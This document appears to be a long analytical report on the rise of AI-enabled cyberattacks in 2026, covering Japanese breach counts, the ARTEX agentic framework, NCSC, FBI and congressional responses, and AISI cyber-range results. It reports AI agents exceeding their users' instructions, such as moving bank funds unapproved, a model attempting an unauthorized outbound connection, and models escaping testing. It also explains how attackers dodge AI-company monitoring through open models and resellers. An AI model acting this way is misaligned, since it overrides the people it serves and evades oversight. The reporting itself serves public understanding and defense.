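|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The commission received an average of 5.6 reports a day from April to June. In the first 16 days of October, it received about 52 a day, about nine times as many.

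Very large breaches increased even faster. The commission received seven reports of breaches affecting more than a million people from April to June, and 22 in 16 days of October. Nervous companies may have started reporting small incidents they would once have ignored, but that would not explain the increase in very large breaches.

The breaches since April affected a cumulative total of about 260 million people, roughly twice Japan's population. Many people are counted more than once because several companies lost their data, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

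#### Why reports are not attacks

When a company stores its data with a contractor, both may report the same breach, and one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports. On November 13, an attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press story. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the commission received from April 1 to October 16.

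Attacks like this one inflate the October total by an unknown amount, but probably not by enough to explain that total. Even if one attack on a provider had caused 300 of the 830 reports, the other 530 would still come to 33 a day, about six times the spring average.

The count is too low in other ways. Banks, insurers and telecommunications companies generally report to other authorities, so the commission left them out, along with government bodies. It also excludes failed attacks. The dates are imprecise too, because a break-in that happened in August but was discovered in October counts toward October's figure.

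The PHP flaws probably had little to do with the surge, because the count stopped on October 16, a day before the first recorded attempt to exploit them.

Private counts also jumped, but by less. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) gives 193 incidents at Japanese companies in October, up 138 percent from September (2.4 times as many). The commission's daily rate of reports rose to about five times September's. The commission also received more than four times as many reports in half the month as Haberler counted in all of October, perhaps because Haberler's figure covers only incidents that became public.

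The surge continued in November. MM Research Institute, a Japanese research company, counted 237 breaches that month, 52 of them at providers of cloud services for businesses, such as email distribution. Until the summer, it had found fewer than ten a month at such providers. They are attractive targets because one break-in can affect the customers of many companies, which gives an attacker scale with or without AI.

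#### How much of the rise AI caused

The commission's table does not record whether attackers used AI. Nippon.com's staff wrote that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but they gave no count and later in the article said only that people think so. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* described the use of Chinese-developed AI as a possibility. Victims often cannot tell whether AI was used, because an AI agent that logs in with a stolen password leaves much the same record as a person who does, apart from the pace.

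If AI caused every report above the spring average, it was behind about 89 percent of the reports in early October, but far fewer cases are documented. Greig and Smalley reported that attackers had used one automated tool, ARTEX, in dozens of attacks in Japan, South Korea and the United States. Dozens of attacks could still produce hundreds of reports if some hit cloud providers, so AI's true share could be almost anywhere from a small fraction to nearly all.

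### Attack software that anyone can download

ARTEX is an *agentic framework*, software that connects an AI model to hacking tools, gives it tasks and keeps track of the results. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had to build its own software of this kind, but a year later an attacker could download it.

ARTEX came out in July 2026 as an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Criminals were misusing it by August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Hacker News. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on October 8. A search of internet scans up to November 24 found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90 percent of which first appeared after the removal. Researchers and legitimate testers ran some of these panels, so the total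 is not a count of attackers, but the timing suggests that removing the original did little to stop the tool from spreading.

Attacks of this kind increased in Britain before Japan's October surge. On November 24, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organizations in several sectors. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found ARTEX was getting the most attention and named five similar frameworks. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks took services offline, while others gave the intruders a foothold for later.

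The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machines, where no AI company sees the requests. When an attacker buys access from a reseller, the AI company sees the reseller's account, not the attacker. Anthropic was able to catch the 2025 espionage campaign and ban the accounts because the requests went through its own systems. That method doesn't work against open models and works less well against resellers, and no AI company can count the attacks made in these ways.

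The NCSC gave no figure to clarify what it meant by "marked". Earlier in 2026, the agency was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had held fairly steady since October 2025, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). That rate covers only serious incidents, so it might not change if cheap AI tools mostly produced smaller ones.

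The finding can also be reconciled with what British officials had said three weeks earlier. When the NCSC published its annual report on November 3, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents was a real prospect. The two statements are consistent if attackers were mostly using AI against old weaknesses rather than new ones, as the November 24 finding describes. Victims may also have needed a few weeks to discover and report attacks from September and October.

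### Agents in bank accounts

In October, Axios reported that major US banks, including JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley, were trying to contain the risks from AI agents they had not vetted. The banks had detected these agents operating inside customers' accounts. The senators who wrote to Clayton in November listed this and the Japanese breaches among four signs of an urgent threat.

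Customers had generally given the agents access to their accounts and supplied their login details, so most of this access was not hacking, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). Because the banks had not authorized the agents, a count of "unauthorized agents" would include many that customers were using for help with their bills.

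Some agents appeared to go beyond what their users had asked. For example, an agent asked to find out why a payment failed might try to move money from the customer's savings to cover it. The transfer would be an attempt to help, not theft, but the customer would not have approved it. This resembles the Hugging Face case on a much smaller scale.

Shared passwords make the problem harder, since a bank that receives the right password has little reason to suspect anyone but the customer. This can make a thief's agent difficult to distinguish from a customer's. If customers could give their agents a separate key that only allowed them to read balances, the bank would know that an agent was present and could automatically block a transfer.

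### The FBI's December warning

On December 5, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against organizations around the world since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes the targets as "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". The attackers used ARTEX and other frameworks at several stages, from reconnaissance to data theft. The FBI had issued an alert about ARTEX alone on November 13, and in December it described the tool as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks.

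The FBI did not say who the attackers were, which agencies they had hit or how many attacks it knew of. Earlier that week, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA's statement is stronger evidence than a general warning because its staff had worked on actual incidents, but "numerous" leaves the number of attacks unclear.

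"Critical infrastructure" can also mislead here, because the two sectors the FBI named were government and law enforcement, not power or water, and it emphasized stolen credentials and data. A month earlier, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) had predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. By the FBI's broad definition, such attacks had already started elsewhere. The FBI reported no case of an AI-enabled attack shutting down a power station or a hospital.

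The FBI called the technology "super intelligence" throughout its warning. Skinner says a Trump administration executive order directs the bureau to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". This makes it more likely that Clayton meant ordinary AI when he spoke of superintelligence in November. The tools in the FBI's warning are not superintelligent in the usual sense, because people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

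### Speed, scale and complexity in the autumn attacks

Speed has the most direct support. The FBI described AI-enabled attacks as significantly faster than attacks by people, with agents quickly changing failed requests and using passwords soon after finding them. The NCSC said that a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

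The FBI advised organizations to set up their systems to cut off stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and to let staff review the decision afterward. For example, if an AI agent needs 20 minutes to get from a stolen password to the customer records, and the security team needs 45 minutes to notice an alarm, discuss it and disable the account, the team will be too late however skilled it is. A rule that automatically disables the account within a minute would stop the agent in time. It would also sometimes lock out an employee who was only working quickly, which a hospital may find harder to accept than an online shop would.

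The evidence that AI raises the scale of attacks is good but imprecise. Agencies in Britain and the United States both reported more attacks across several sectors, and reports in Japan rose at least sevenfold. The NCSC said scale should increase because the frameworks cost little to run and search exhaustively. A human intruder who fails to get into a small company after an afternoon will probably move on, but an agent can keep trying overnight for very little money. Companies that were never worth an expert's time therefore become worth attacking. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals.

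The British finding is evidence against Clayton's claim that AI raises the complexity of cyber operations. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical criminal could not already get. The attacks were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, whereas a sophisticated operation would normally try to stay hidden.

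But an attack can combine familiar weaknesses in a complicated way. The FBI said that AI-enabled attacks quickly chain together several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. For example, a company might leave its staff directory visible, forget to delete a test account, and let that account read old backups, one of which contains an administrator's password. A security scanner might rate each of the first three mistakes as low risk, and staff would fix them last, even though an intruder could combine them with the password to take over the whole network.

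A company with 40 minor mistakes has 40 × 39 × 38 = 59,280 possible ordered chains of three. At one minute each, a single agent would need 41 days to try them all, and 100 agents would need about ten hours. Most chains make no sense and a good intruder would skip them, so the real work is much smaller. Still, the arithmetic shows how speed and scale can produce some complexity by themselves. This is also why the FBI recommends first fixing the mistakes that lie on a path to important systems, rather than simply working down a list sorted by severity.

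So the autumn attacks provide some evidence that AI helps attackers chain more small mistakes together, but no evidence that it gives them new techniques. Attackers chained small mistakes together long before AI, and a skilled human team with more time could have carried out every attack the two agencies reported.

### Whether ordinary security practice is enough

The NCSC itself gave the best argument against alarm when it said that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Organizations already know they should install patches, delete unused accounts, require a second proof of identity at login and keep private systems off the public internet. Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* describes a ransomware attack run by AI that began with an exposed system whose owner had not installed an available patch. The patch would have stopped the attack at the start.

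Several security specialists had made a related argument in September, after the models escaped from testing. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, said in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that companies could monitor their agents, limit what they are allowed to do and detect unusual behavior, though this would sacrifice some capability and speed. Matt Tait, who once worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said there was no chance of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need machines found almost only in data centers.

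Tait's point is a good reply to fears of a model that escapes and can't be switched off, but it is less relevant to the autumn attacks, in which people deliberately used open models or resold access to commercial ones. Hartman's controls have a similar limit. They work when the company running the agent wants to restrain it, as OpenAI presumably did in July, but an attacker running ARTEX will not switch them on.

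The NCSC's argument applies to the autumn attacks and is probably right about most of them. But "nearly all" is a share, and the number of victims also depends on the number of attacks. If good practice stops 95 percent of attacks, 100 attacks produce five break-ins and 700 produce 35. To keep the number at five, defenses would have to stop 99.3 percent. Security practice could therefore work as well as it did in spring while the number of victims rose sevenfold.

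Many organizations also do not follow good practice, and some cannot. The NCSC blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed. Security experts in Japan said that slow decisions inside companies were allowing damage to spread. The senators reminded Clayton that patching is slow even where a fix exists. A small hospital may depend on a machine whose maker has gone out of business and will never issue another patch. The hospital could still put the machine on a separate network, though that costs money.

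Skeptics could fairly blame this on management and budgets and say that AI has merely exposed the failure, but attacks have still risen. Horne said much the same when he launched the annual report, arguing that the risk came from weaknesses that organizations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at enormous scale.

The NCSC's finding is also limited to attacks that somebody noticed. Noisy attacks on familiar weaknesses are the easiest to notice, while an intruder who quietly used an unknown flaw would be missing from the sample. The agency warned that future frameworks may be stealthier. The finding came a week before the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a statement on the progress of frontier models.

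Defenders are also adopting AI, but they may take longer to benefit. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC post that announced the November 24 finding, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), had recently said that AI was likely to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems were not yet reliable enough. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, so an agent that succeeds one time in 50 is still worth running, whereas a bank could not accept a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down its payment system one time in 50.

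## November 2026: outages, questions in Congress and a third post for Clayton

On November 12, 2026, Clayton's task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies, emergency services and other critical infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks. The next day, a network failure grounded flights across the United States. It was one of several large outages that month, and many Americans feared that hackers had caused them.

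### Reporting attacks without legal risk

At the meeting, Emil Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The group also looked for ways to let infrastructure operators report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

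The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already provides part of that protection. Suppose a bank notices an AI agent trying thousands of stolen passwords from 30 internet addresses. Other banks could block those addresses if they had the list. But the bank's lawyers might worry that inspecting the traffic breaks wiretap law, that giving the list to the government could lead to a lawsuit, and that cooperating with competitors breaks antitrust law. The 2015 law removes these risks when a company monitors its systems for defense or shares signs of a threat with the government or other companies.

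The law does not excuse the mistake that let an attacker in. If a hospital ignores a patch for a year and then reports a break-in, nobody can sue it for sharing the attacker's addresses, but patients can still sue over their stolen records. The task force may therefore want broader protection than the law gives. That would probably bring in more reports, but if it covered negligence, it would also remove one reason to install patches on time.

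The law's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it through short renewals. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding bill moved the law's expiry date to December 11, 2026. That date still stood on November 23, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

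The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is partly about the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, which has the same initials as the law. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of conflating the two, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul's free-speech concern may deserve a vote, but companies' sharing of attackers' addresses does not depend on the result of that vote.

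Thirty-five business groups urged Congress on November 1 to pass the ten-year renewal. They argued that AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, so defenders must share information faster (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). This is a good argument for sharing. An attacker who uses the same tool against 50 companies may leave similar traces at each, and a warning from the first victim can protect the other 49 if it reaches them before the attack does.

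It is less clear how much sharing depends on a long renewal. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange information about attacks. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" under the short renewals, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. His statement carries some weight because his group would benefit from a long renewal. Another lapse would probably not end existing partnerships immediately, but it could discourage a small utility that has never shared anything from starting.

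Daniel preferred a medium-term renewal that would give Congress time to update the law for AI. For example, he wanted the law to mention distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another one on its answers.

### The outages

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, November 13. In Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), the agency said its telecommunications network had received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 per second. A modern web server can easily handle that rate, but the attempts destabilized the FAA's older equipment, disrupting radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 centers that guide planes between airports.

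Some radar and radio links kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Operators canceled about 12,500 flights that day, though the ground stop did not cause all of the cancellations.

The FAA found excess traffic at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router at the El Dorado site. The network stabilized when L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the problem began and on about 60 similar ones.

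A broadcast sends the same message to many devices at once, and in a badly configured network the copies can multiply. If every device that receives a message passes it on to three others, one message becomes 59,049 after ten rounds. The FAA was still looking for the root cause and did not say that this had happened, but its remedy suggests that it suspected something similar.

The FAA blamed its old network and said its modernization program was not at fault. But sources told CBS News that an update to the network had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). Both accounts can be partly right if a new router started a flood that newer equipment elsewhere would have withstood.

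Officials gave much less detail about the other outages.

| Service | Date | Explanation by November 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | November 13 | Flood of data from two sites; root cause under investigation |
| Major banks | Reported November 16 | Patching and upgrades, according to Clayton |
| United Airlines departures | Reported November 16 | A technology issue, according to the airline |
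| Microsoft services, including Outlook | Mid-November | Maintenance and technical changes, according to Clayton |
| Apple services | Mid-November | Patching and upgrades at technology companies, according to Clayton |
| A classified NSA communications network | Mid-November | Maintenance related to PHP, according to Clayton |

The NSA outage is the only one in the table that officials publicly tied to specific software with flaws that AI had helped expose.

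### The senators' letter

On November 17, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, wrote to Clayton that AI was rapidly making it easier to find and exploit flaws and that "our defenses are not keeping pace". In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, they cited the PHP flaws, the agents in bank accounts and the Japanese breaches. They also cited a test by the AI company Cohere in which a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without authorization. They acknowledged that the test did not establish deliberate malice.

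They asked the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies to work on two priorities. One was to use AI to defend existing systems by continuously finding flaws, developing and testing fixes, and blocking attacks before they spread. They wanted these tools to reach hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as large technology companies.

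The other priority is to secure the defensive agents. An agent with permission to repair a hospital's software could also damage it or exceed its instructions. The senators wanted the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set rules for testing such agents, limiting their access and monitoring them. These rules could make hospitals more willing to use defensive agents, though they would not restrain attackers' agents.

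The senators also proposed a national "grand challenge" to show that AI can shorten the time from the discovery of a critical flaw to effective protection. That time is a better measure than the number of flaws found because it includes the weeks that owners spend testing and installing a patch. It also reflects the benefit of temporary protection, such as filters.

But an average could hide the organizations that take longest to protect their systems. If 90 owners take two days and ten take 100 days, the average is just under 12 days, even though those ten remain exposed for more than three months. Volunteers for the challenge are also likely to be better prepared than most organizations. NIST would get a more representative result if it also published the time taken by the slowest tenth and included small organizations with old equipment.

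The plan depends on CISA and NIST, which have both lost capacity. CISA would help spread the defensive tools, but it lost staff in 2025 and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump's second term began. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief, to lead it. Daniel told Roll Call that cuts in staff and money had led CISA to issue fewer alerts and NIST to add context to only some reported vulnerabilities.

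Greig and Smalley reported that Clayton had not commented on the letter by November 18. He had spoken publicly about using AI to find and patch flaws, which is close to the senators' first request, but he had not committed the task force to the milestones, agency responsibilities or funding they wanted in a plan. The task force's 120-day charter would expire 87 days after the senators wrote.

### What Clayton told the House

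The next day, Clayton testified to the House Homeland Security Committee that the outages were "not a coordinated or state sponsored attack", according to *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin and the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, agreed.

Their confidence varied. Raia saw "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity in any of the incidents, but said the FBI would keep working to be certain. Mullin was "98 percent confident" that no adversary was involved. Clayton limited his conclusion to what officials knew that day. Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that Mullin had earlier said on television that AI might have caused the ground stop, and that Mullin and Transportation Secretary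 Sean Duffy had given varying explanations for it.

The evidence favors an accident as the cause of the ground stop, although the changing explanations gave people reason to be suspicious. The FAA traced the excess traffic to two sites, knew that its contractor was installing equipment at one of them, and saw the network recover when the contractor cut both off. An attacker could in theory have tampered with the router, but no public evidence suggests this. For most of the other outages, the public had little evidence beyond what officials said.

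Clayton offered a broader explanation at the hearing. He said advances in computing are leading organizations to patch and upgrade their systems more often, and that the work is harder when a network includes equipment from several decades. On Fox Business the previous day, he had said institutions were taking systems down to install patches "on a much larger scale". Sometimes a system does not restart properly or fails to hand work over to the next one.

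This explanation fits his statement that the outages were separate. If an average of one upgrade a week fails badly enough to make national news, and the failures are independent, the chance of four or more in a given week is about 2 percent. If organizations upgrade twice as often and the same share of upgrades fails, the average rises to two a week and the chance of four or more rises to about 14 percent. Doubling the number of upgrades therefore makes such a cluster about seven times as likely, even when the failures are unrelated.

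Mullin said the administration would hold a call with companies about warning their customers before large upgrades. He stressed that this would be a conversation and that the government was not pressuring anyone. An airline that knew its network supplier was changing routers on Friday could have extra staff ready for an outage, though the warning would not prevent one. People would also be less likely to mistake a failed upgrade for an attack. However, attackers can learn of a flaw from a public notice about an urgent patch before every owner has fixed it.

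### Why the outages do not settle the claim about AI

If hackers had caused the outages, that alone would not have shown that AI increases the speed, scale or complexity of attacks, because they could have used older tools. A router fault does not weaken the evidence from Britain, Japan and the FBI that attackers use AI. Someone can therefore accept Clayton's account of the outages but reject his claim about AI, or accept the claim but reject the account.

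Outages are a poor sign of attacks, and serious attacks can happen without them. A spy in a government database or a thief copying customer records wants the system to keep running so that nobody investigates. An extortionist may shut systems down, but usually announces it to demand money.

If AI finds more flaws and owners rush to fix them, AI can cause outages without any attack. That would support Clayton's claim that AI increases the speed and scale of defensive operations. There was little evidence of this in November, since officials publicly linked only the NSA outage to such flaws. The FAA did not say that L3Harris was installing the El Dorado router to fix a vulnerability, so the ground stop may have had nothing to do with AI.

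Accepting more outages can be sensible if faster patching prevents break-ins. Suppose a bank can install a patch today with a 2 percent chance of a day's outage, or test it for two weeks and lower that chance to 0.5 percent. Waiting cuts the outage risk by 1.5 percentage points. If a break-in would cost the bank ten times as much as the outage, waiting makes sense only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.15 percentage points. When attackers can build an exploit within a day, the increase may well be larger than that, and the bank should install the patch sooner.

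The same reasoning leads to a different answer for air traffic control, where an outage may do far more harm than a lost day at a bank. The FAA would have a stronger reason to test first and isolate the flawed system in the meantime. *‘What the hell is going on?’* (Geller, 2026) presents the November outages as a preview of such problems. As AI finds more serious flaws, businesses will have to upgrade old computer systems not designed for today's threats.

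#### The November 22 interviews

Clayton appeared on three Sunday television programs on November 22. On CNN, he told Americans to expect more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" as agencies and businesses modernize, Isenstadt and Curi reported. On ABC, he repeated that the outages were neither coordinated nor state-sponsored.

He declined to discuss reported cyberattacks on the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, and did not say who was responsible, what they took or whether they used AI. He may have wanted to protect an investigation or avoid revealing to the intruders how much the government knew. These reports are more relevant to his claim about AI than the outages are, because they concern suspected attacks. His denial that the outages were an attack does not cover these incidents, but his refusal to discuss them doesn't confirm the reports either. Until officials say how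 the intruders worked, neither incident can count as evidence for or against his claim.

### Acting national cyber director

On November 19, Trump announced that he had chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director. By November 22, Axios had learned that Clayton would do the job until the Senate confirmed her. A White House official told Axios that Davies had such strong support that Trump decided to nominate her for the permanent post instead of keeping her in an acting role. In the meantime, she is to work in the office as Clayton's senior adviser.

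Davies has nearly two decades of experience in technology, including senior roles at Barclays Africa, Siemens and Unilever. At the Pentagon, she has overseen efforts to modernize old systems and protect military networks. Clayton's background is mainly in law and finance, so she should fill a gap in technical experience.

The national cyber director coordinates policy, advises the president and reviews agencies' cybersecurity budgets. The director can tell the Department of Agriculture, for example, that its budget neglects old computers, but cannot direct military, intelligence or law enforcement operations. The director also cannot order Microsoft to delay an update or a bank to install a patch. CISA, part of Mullin's department, can order civilian federal agencies to fix urgent flaws.

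The new post therefore gives Clayton more influence over plans and spending than control over networks. He could still use that influence to help with the senators' requests. As head of the task force, he can propose that agencies replace unsupported software, and as acting cyber director, he can press them to include the cost in their budgets. Congress would have to provide the money.

The White House official said Clayton had already worked closely with the cyber director's office, the National Security Council and the NSA as head of the task force. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary appointment, because a newcomer would have had to build those relationships while attacks were rising. Isenstadt and Curi noted that the arrangement puts two critical national security roles under one official. Clayton also leads the task force, which gives him three posts.

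Combining the posts creates a conflict of interest as well as extra work. An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in foreign officials' phones may want to keep it secret and use it for spying. If Americans use the same phones, a cyber director would normally want the maker to fix it. Separate officials could each argue for one side, but Clayton now has to represent both, at a time when AI may be finding many more such flaws. Davies could argue for repair as his adviser, but Clayton is her superior.

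Clayton also now has a larger stake in how the public understands a failure. When he assessed the outages on November 18, he was an intelligence chief with no formal responsibility for government-wide cybersecurity policy. If a foreign government attacked US networks now, he would help determine what had happened and also answer for the policy that had failed to prevent it. An outside review of major incidents would help, especially if it published the technical causes, as the FAA began to do after the ground stop.

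The Senate can take months to act on such nominations. Trump's first choice to lead CISA waited for much of 2025 and withdrew in 2026 without a confirmation vote. A similar delay for Davies would leave Clayton with all three posts when the task force's charter ends on February 12. Unless Congress acts, the information-sharing law will lapse for a third time on December 11, while the task force is still working out how to persuade companies to report attacks.

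## Early December 2026: stronger models and weaknesses in encryption

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. The attacks recorded that autumn had mostly used familiar techniques, so they gave little support to Clayton's point about complexity. AISI's tests are better evidence of this because they measure whether a model can complete a long attack. Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

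### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attackers or defenders. AISI's early tests were mostly "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these puzzles are less complex than real attacks and poorly represent the monitoring an intruder would face. A model can do well on them and still struggle in a network, where it must keep track of the passwords it has found and decide which machine to try next.

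AISI divides an attack on a range into steps, gives each model several attempts, and reports the average number of steps completed and how many attempts reached the end. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and cannot retry, it will finish all 32 about 3 percent of the time. At 96 percent per step, it will finish 27 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 72 percent. A modest gain in reliability at each step can therefore turn a model that rarely completes an attack into one that usually does.

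### From April to December

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April. AISI reported that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in six of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

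AISI also estimates how long a task models can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year instead of threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

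The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices and has no planted way in.

| Model | Successful runs on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
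|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

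Twelve runs are enough to rule out luck as the main explanation, because a model with a 75 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 only about 3 percent of the time. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 or $11 per hour of work, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a capable model that the security firm Calif had used to show how dangerous the PHP flaw was, failed every attempt on Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

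The way the Astra models worked is most relevant to Clayton's point about complexity. AISI said they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign relied mostly on tools that professional testers already used, whereas a model that can build its own tools is less limited by what other people have published.

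OpenAI had already given both models its "Critical" rating for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when told only the goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. Those results mostly concern the ability to plan and carry out an attack, since Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

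Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software products. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of the challenges labeled easy and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "elite" category. On a separate set of complete attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

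### What the test conditions mean for real networks

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) cautions that the results therefore do not reflect public use, where a customer who asks GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company should meet refusals and filters. The safeguards matter less to someone who can bypass them, steal the model or wait for an equally capable open one. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones, and AISI later found a narrower gap. It warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the big jumps of 2026. If they do within six months of the November tests, anyone could download a model with this ability by about May 2027.

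The range also had no active defenders. Suppose a security team has a 10 percent chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would then succeed about 1 percent of the time, one lasting 15.4 hours about 20 percent, and one lasting 5.3 hours about 57 percent. Against a real company, the newer model's speed may be worth far more than the $261 it saves. But real defenders might do better than 10 percent, especially if the model sets off many alarms because its test didn't penalize that.

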